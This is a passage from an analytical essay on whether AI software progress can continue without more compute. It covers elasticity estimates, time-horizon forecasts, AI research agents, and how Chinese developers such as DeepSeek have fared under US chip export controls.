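A steady rise in the index can't show how much of the progress came from software, because different combinations of compute growth and software progress can produce the same rise. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 a year and k is 0.168. If training compute grows fivefold, it contributes 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27, which leaves about half of the progress to software. If compute only doubles, it contributes 0.12, and software contributes nearly 80 percent of the progress. If compute doesn't grow, all of the progress comes from software. Even if we knew that compute grew fivefold,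 software's share would be 41 percent using the k from the Llama 2 models and 65 percent using the one from Llama 3.1.

Researchers would need two things to choose between these cases: the training compute of the leading models of 2026, which developers do not disclose, and newer families of models for estimating k. Even then, a single number would not show differences between skills. Astra leads in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, and a developer may have used better data in one field and more compute in another.

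The limited public evidence suggests that software has accounted for a large share of progress since mid-2025. Epoch AI observes in its essay that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and credits better data more than new algorithms. If the largest training runs stopped growing after Grok 4, software in the usual sense has supplied nearly all the progress since then. But OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, and the standard method counts as software any gains that came from using the additional chips for experiments, synthetic data and longer reasoning.

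## Whether software can advance without more compute

If researchers need ever more compute to improve software, a shortage of chips slows software progress too. In that case, the scarcity of supercomputers doesn't support the 2023 comment's conclusion that gains will come from software.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers can rarely prove on paper that a new training method is better. They train one model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes before the company uses the method in a full training run. OpenAI used most of its compute on experiments in 2024, which suggests that it could not have learned the same things by reasoning alone.

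Useful experiments may also require more compute as frontier models grow, because a test at 10²⁰ FLOP may provide little evidence about whether a method will work in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated, and found that the most important ones help mainly in large training runs. The researchers replaced components of a small, modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with older ones, a procedure called ablation. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. The components included the optimizer, which decides how to change the parameters after each batch, and the method for keeping track of word order. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute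 needed by less than a factor of two.

They also compared the modern design with an LSTM, the kind of language model that Transformers replaced after 2017. Together, the changes they tested cut the compute requirement 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the changes partly solve the same problems. They used published estimates for three changes they had not tested: better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. These raise the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

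Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers made the models larger. They trained both designs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Suppose the avoidable part of the prediction error shrinks in proportion to C^(−m) for the Transformer and C^(−n) for the LSTM, with m larger than n. The Transformer's advantage then grows in proportion to

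C^(1 − n ÷ m),

where C is the LSTM's training compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers' figure for compute budgets in 2023, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data adds a factor of 3.7 at that size but almost nothing in small runs. The remaining inventions add only 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of it.

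If compute stopped growing, these advantages would stop growing too. In the researchers' example, a series of mixture-of-experts models keeps the same design but uses more compute each year. The models' efficiency rises by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Some of what earlier studies count as yearly software progress may therefore come from applying old inventions in larger runs, and would end when the runs stopped getting larger.

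Developers whose compute isn't growing may also miss new inventions of this kind, because a method that cuts compute needs 300-fold in a huge run can look unremarkable in a small one. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that his team at the University of Chicago similarly concluded that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

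The effect's existence is much more certain than its size. The researchers extrapolated across a roughly millionfold increase in compute, and they suspect that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent either way, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI credits for much recent progress, and they considered only inventions up to 2023, before reasoning models.

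Software progress may also depend less on scale in the future than it has in the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. This is plausible, but no frontier developer has yet had to work with a fixed supply for long.

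### Replacing chips with researchers

If a company can't get more chips for experiments, it can hire more researchers, who may design better experiments and waste fewer of them. Economists describe this kind of replacement with a production function,

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labor, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), says how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1, they are good enough substitutes that labor alone can raise output without limit.

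Suppose a company's compute is fixed and its research labor grows tenfold or a hundredfold. With a = 0.5 and output starting at 1, the results are:

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

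If σ = 0.5, ten times the labor multiplies output by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8. Even infinitely many researchers would only double output, because they would remove the second term in the parentheses but leave the first.

An elasticity of substitution (σ) just below 1 still leaves room for much faster software progress, although people often treat σ = 1 as the line between a compute bottleneck and no bottleneck. Tom Davidson makes this point in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold, and a company could go years without noticing that limit.

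Research output is the effort that goes into improving software, and the same effort may buy less improvement as ideas get harder to find. In a standard model of innovation,

yearly gain in A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, some researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

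This equation gives a rough idea of how much efficiency would rise if research inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and research inputs have tripled each year. If φ = 0 and λ = 1, which fits those rates, efficiency would rise about 6.5-fold over the five years after inputs froze. If φ and λ are both 0.5, which fits equally well, it would rise 14-fold. If the old trend continued, it would rise 243-fold. Under either set of values, software would keep improving after the freeze, but much too slowly to make up for the lost growth in compute.

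### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each observation, they estimated headcount, wages, research compute and the rental price of compute.

Their method relies on relative prices. Compute became much cheaper compared with researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, a company that wants to keep its costs down should respond by using much more compute per researcher. If companies do minimize their costs, then

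ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

This version gives σ = 2.58, so labor and compute look like strong substitutes. But it treats an experiment of a given size as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at the scale of frontier models. The number a company can run is

x × K ÷ C,

where C is the compute in its frontier training runs. If researchers can learn just as much from experiments a thousandth as large, x is 1,000. The second version gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

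In the earlier example, ten times the labor would raise output 4.6-fold if the first estimate is right and hardly at all if the second is. Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Test | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
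| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That overstates the similarity for the first version, because calculating compute prices differently moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it.

The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in their data. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which mostly explains the nearly perfect fit (an R² of 0.98). A constant error in the fraction wouldn't change σ, but if the true fraction rose or fell over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

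Better statistical methods would not make up for so small a sample. Training runs grew, chips got cheaper and companies hired more people at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The headcounts also include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct, and there is little reason in their data to prefer either.

### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

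*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that experiment compute is the only input to software progress, so it does not address whether other inputs could substitute for compute. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. The time horizons of leading models doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

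In the model, a developer's effective compute, C × A, determines the time horizon of its AI models, and its experiments determine how fast A grows. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

The researchers checked the first step with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer changed the models' size but largely kept the same method. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and a single slope shared by both families explained 91 percent of the variation within them. The trend flattened somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers had to infer many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

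They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, a model would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaching 80 percent would take seven years longer. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, and even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

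These dates depend on the assumption that labor can't replace compute. In an appendix, the researchers add human labor with an elasticity of 1 and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute still cuts the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45 percent, rather than the 50 percent without labor. But AI could make research labor grow much faster than OpenAI can hire. On the appendix's figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow nearly sevenfold every year to make up the difference, since a one-time sevenfold increase would help only temporarily.

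*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and criticizes how METR estimates time horizons, so the predicted delays are more informative than the exact dates.

### Cheaper experiments

People who think software could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips argue that software progress reduces the amount of compute that research needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute required for experiments as well as training runs. If training a test model takes a third as much compute next year, the same cluster can train three times as many.

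Better algorithms let the same cluster run more tests if the test model's abilities are fixed. But Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms don't change the ratio of research compute to frontier training compute, because they make both equally more productive. If each test must use a certain fraction of the frontier run's compute, researchers can run no more tests than before. Still, if compute were frozen, the frontier run would also stop growing, so the number of such tests would at least stay constant.

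The other way to save compute is to learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this means raising x. Their result holds for any fixed x, however large, but if AI systems became steadily better than people at predicting large runs from small ones, x would grow and loosen the bottleneck. Scale-dependent inventions make this harder, because a test at a single small size can't show that a method's advantage will grow. A series of small tests may reveal the trend, as happened when researchers compared the Transformer with the LSTM.

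Choosing experiments well would also help, because a company with good judgment about what to test runs fewer experiments that fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research made by AI models and human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the comparison didn't measure how much compute better decisions save.

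### Research by AI agents

AI agents have become a large part of the research workforce at OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median researcher there was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day, mostly through coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows median spending near zero in February, around $150 in June and July, and roughly $600 in late August.

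In October, Epoch AI estimated that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Such growth can't continue for long, since after another year of it the median researcher would be spending about $2.5 million a day.

All these amounts use the prices OpenAI charges customers, which probably exceed its own costs. At the summer's price of nearly $3 an hour per H100, $600 would rent about eight of them for a day, and $7,000 would rent almost a hundred. Agents thus turn compute into research labor. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, but OpenAI did not give the current figure.

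If the supply of chips is fixed, chips that run agents cannot also run experiments. Suppose a company gives agents half of its research compute, and this raises its research labor tenfold. In the earlier production function, K falls to 0.5 while L rises to 10. Research output then rises 3.7-fold if σ is 2 and 2.2-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output falls by 5 percent, because the company has plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. In that case the company would do better to move fewer chips, but its output would still less than double.

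OpenAI's experience doesn't show which case is closest. The Rundown AI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the agents' contribution is unclear. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

If AI agents improve software, and better software makes better agents, progress might speed up without new chips. Tadepalli models when AI labor can replace human labor in this loop but leaves compute bottlenecks to later research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for bottlenecks and try to measure whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself on fixed compute.

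In their calculation, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, research effort rises by about 1 percent (0.065 × 15). They estimate that a 1 percent rise in effort eventually raises efficiency by another 1 percent, so each gain leads to another of about the same size. If each point raises productivity by more than 15 percent, progress accelerates by itself, and if it raises productivity by less, each round of gains is smaller than the one before.

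They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had improved by 16 points over the relevant period. Fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but even that works out to only 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. On these numbers, a 1 percent gain produces another 0.6 percent, then less than 0.4, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero unless other inputs grow.

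However, the 15 percent threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. If it grows sixfold and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, which matches the estimate. If it grows tenfold, the threshold is 7 percent and the loop would already sustain itself. But agent spending has grown rapidly, so research inputs have been growing faster than the calculation assumes, which raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the return on each index point has been rising. Their finding that the loop is too weak is reasonable for now, but it could easily be wrong.

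Direct evidence on what agents achieve with more compute is less encouraging. METR tested them on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, possibly because they had found the easy improvements and couldn't find harder ones. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, and a better agent might well do better.

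Even very capable agents may speed up only part of the work. If half the cost of training comes from a process that agents don't know how to improve, eliminating the other half only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the unimproved process becomes the bottleneck.

Parker Whitfill worked on the elasticity estimates, the time horizon forecast and the study of feedback loops, so the three are not fully independent. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Whitfill, argues that the whole debate rests on shakier data than most people realize. The best test would be for a frontier developer to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they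 would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

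## What developers with few chips have achieved

US export controls have created a natural experiment in how AI developers perform with less compute. No frontier developer has tested this by giving its research teams random amounts of compute. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, which has many skilled AI researchers and several well-funded developers. If better software can replace compute, these developers should be able to keep up without the chips. The experiment is rough because Chinese companies also invest less in AI than American ones, and some have obtained restricted chips anyway.

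### China's share of the chips

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. China's share had been falling. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after tighter US controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports.

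Huawei's own data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, reached an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The world's largest site had about that many two years earlier. By November 2026, Horinger had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. But Horinger's power capacity was 170 megawatts, 18 percent of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives for Colossus 2. Huawei's chips therefore provided only about 40 percent as much rated computing capacity per watt as those at Colossus 2.

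Memory limits Huawei even more than it limits Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 Chinese memory factories should narrow the memory gap to 11-fold, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte will grow to ninefold. Huawei would then produce about 1 ÷ (11 × 9), or 1 percent, of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only 11 percent.

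A change in US policy could help China much faster. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 to China. The chip has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also quadruple the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

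### Money or chips

DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese developers, was limited more by its supply of chips than by money. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded it and had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told an interviewer in July 2024, "Money has never been the problem for us," and said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates the interview, also includes a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek actually had access to more than 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation.

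Liang's answer seems to have changed by 2026. DeepSeek had just raised about $7 billion, its first outside money, when minutes of his meeting with investors leaked. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are authentic, but Liang was reportedly frustrated enough by the online posts to suspend a second round of fundraising (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). In the minutes, he attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing resources, and blames both export controls and lower Chinese investment. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Either Patel's guess was far too high or he and Liang were counting different chips. At typical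 efficiency, 20,000 H100s would take more than three years to train Grok 4, or perhaps half that with 8-bit arithmetic.

Liang also told the investors that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new money on compute. That seems too pessimistic if only the final training run is counted. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost roughly $600 million at $3 per GPU-hour. If the final run accounts for a tenth of R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would cost about $6 billion. That is most of what DeepSeek had raised, and it excludes the chips needed to serve the model to customers.

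DeepSeek lacked high-quality labeled data as well as money and chips. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation, Liang says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labeling data. He first says the company can't afford as much high-quality labeling as American developers, then that the real bottleneck is time. He says Chinese companies had been working seriously on labeling for only about half a year, and that more money or chips would not speed them up.

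### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that came out in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token. The router sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their results:

y = g₁ × E₁(x) + … + g_k × E_k(x).

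Here x is the layer's input, E_i(x) is the output of one of the chosen experts, and g_i is its weight. The other experts do no work on that token, so training compute depends on the active parameters rather than the total. According to DeepSeek's technical report on the model, V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation, though it would probably have produced a better model. The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and they constantly send tokens to one another, so one slow machine can delay thousands of others.

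DeepSeek's second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when a model reads or writes long texts. In a standard model, each layer has many "heads", and each head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. A layer with 32 heads and 128 numbers per list would store 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers for each token. DeepSeek's method stores one compressed list instead and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. A compressed list of 576 numbers, the size used in V3, would take up 7 percent of that space. ChinaTalk gives a range of 5 to 13 percent. Operators can then serve more users with the same chips. DeepSeek-V2, the first model with this design, cost one-seventieth as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

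V3 also does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where developers had usually used 16-bit ones. This speeds up the arithmetic and halves the memory each number takes up. However, 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so very small numbers may be rounded to zero and very large ones may not fit. DeepSeek divides the numbers into small blocks, scales each block to fit the available range, and keeps the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In its tests on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit version's.

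These methods save a great deal of compute, but they don't show that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient than its American rivals. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers, despite having fewer chips, needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same results. He attributed one doubling to weaker model design and training, and the other to learning less from their data. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so a developer with 50 times as many chips can copy them.

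### The cost of V3

DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure covers pre-training, training on longer texts, and post-training. DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the 2,048 GPUs, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. Edelman's two prices for GPT-4 differed for the same reason.

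The number of hours is plausible. To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each GPU had to run at about a third of its rated 16-bit speed, which is not unusual. The final run therefore didn't require secret chips, though the experiments before it may have. If DeepSeek divided its R&D compute spending as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, the final run made up 10 to 23 percent of the total, which was then about $25–58 million. OpenAI spent far more on R&D compute in 2024, at $5 billion.

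### Larger models on Chinese chips

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei did not say which stage of training used them. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leaked minutes show that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950s, fewer than larger Chinese companies got. Liang considered the 16,000 chips equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones.

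In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 serves as many tokens as three to five Ascend chips and does as much training as eight to ten. By his estimates, four to one is a fair rate for serving customers but not for training. The 16,000 chips could probably handle all of DeepSeek's current customer traffic, which would leave its Nvidia chips free for training. DeepSeek also improved the smaller version of V4 in July without changing its size or design. The company says that after more post-training, this version outperformed the preview of the larger one on several coding and agent tests.

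Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model like V3, and about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active. Ryan Cunningham calculates that training it on more than 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 33 days if the chips ran at 30 percent of their rated speed. He considers Meituan's claim feasible, though nobody can check it independently. LongCat performs much worse than the leading models.

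A larger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, probably took a little over 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4 in 2023. This estimate assumes the same token count as LongCat because Moonshot hasn't published one for Kimi K3. Fifty thousand of Huawei's newest chips could repeat the run in about 49 days, and the same number of GB300s could do it in about five. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Chinese developers can make up for worse chips by using more of them and training for longer, but this doesn't replace compute with better software.

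### The lag of open models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 the gap was three months and about 7 points. The table shows some scores from Epoch AI's data with its estimates of training compute, which are speculative for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

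| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
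| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, although the margins of error are several points wide. Alibaba and OpenAI released open models within days of each other, trained with almost the same compute, and Alibaba's did better, but OpenAI had less reason to give away its best work.

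Four months may be a low estimate of the lag. Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months after GPT-5 and still scored slightly lower. Moonshot's next model, K2.6, reached 152 points in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. The lag also depends on whether one uses announcement or release dates. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't sell access to it until April 2025, a difference as large as the average lag.

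The gap between open and closed models is wider in more specialized tests. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months.

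Liang himself put the gap between DeepSeek and the leading American companies at 12 to 18 months, according to the minutes. He may have had unreleased models in mind, or abilities that benchmarks measure poorly. Because he was asking investors to pay for more chips, he had some reason to stress how far behind DeepSeek was, but he also had to persuade them that it could catch up.

The reader who predicted in 2023 that open models would stay close to the frontier has been right so far, if a lag of four to seven months counts as close. The prediction will also hold only if developers keep publishing their models. Liang has promised to do so, but Alibaba already sells some of its models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

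### Distillation, smuggling and borrowed methods

Chinese developers are following other companies, and by most estimates the compute needed to match an existing model falls several-fold a year. So even if they can come within months of the frontier with 5 percent of the chips, that does not by itself show that software is a good substitute for compute. In the minutes, Liang says that DeepSeek gets results comparable to those of American companies with a twentieth of their compute. Combined with a lag of 12 to 18 months, this implies an efficiency gain of 7- to 20-fold a year, which is impressive but within the normal range for catching up.

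Distillation is one way to catch up quickly. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with its own reasoning model, R1. It trained a smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning and answers. The smaller model then solved 73 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning. A developer could do the same with a competitor's model. If each answer runs to 10,000 tokens and the price is $10 per million tokens, 800,000 answers would cost $80,000. Leading developers forbid this and often hide their models' full reasoning, so a competitor would get less from each answer than DeepSeek got from R1. Distillation can't explain why V3's design needs so little arithmetic and memory.

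Smuggled chips add little to China's total, but they could matter a great deal to a single developer. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, that is about 80,000 chips. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024 alone. Either number would add roughly a tenth to the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own, but it is several times what DeepSeek says it has. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than its competitors do because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, and no one has published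 a good estimate of how many they use.

Developers that copy a published method skip the failed experiments behind it and the compute those experiments used. Before DeepSeek designed its own models, most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek's compressed attention is now just as easy to copy. The young researcher who first proposed it needed a team and several months to make it work, but anyone can now read how they did it. Liang thinks that keeping such methods secret only delays competitors.

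### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An independent group could test how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's V3 by training the model's published design on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when the web contained few answers written by AI. If the new model did nearly as well as V3, the design would explain most of V3's performance. If it did much worse, V3's training data must have been important, and some of that data may have come from other companies' models. One full-sized run would cost several million dollars. The group would also need to reproduce DeepSeek's filtering of web text, which the company has not fully described.

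New tests that nobody has trained for would help too. A model that has mostly learned to copy another model's answers should do relatively badly on problems unlike the ones its developer collected. The seven-month lag on furniture photos suggests such copying, but Chinese developers may have just put less work into vision.

Auditors would need records of all the GPU-hours and electricity a developer used, including for experiments, to find out whether hidden chips explain the small lag. They could then compare developers by total R&D compute. Meituan's run on Chinese hardware already provides evidence, because restricted Nvidia chips can't explain it. The resulting model was well short of the frontier.

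Large exports of H200s would be the best test of whether a shortage of chips is what holds Chinese developers back. If it is, the lag should shrink within a year or so of delivery, most of all for developers that already had money and good researchers. If the lag stays at four to seven months, the more likely limit is data, experience or the wait for someone else's model to copy. Neither result would show how fast a developer with few chips can advance when it has no one to follow. To show that, such a developer would have to reach a level that no closed model had reached before, and none had done so on Epoch AI's index by May 2026.
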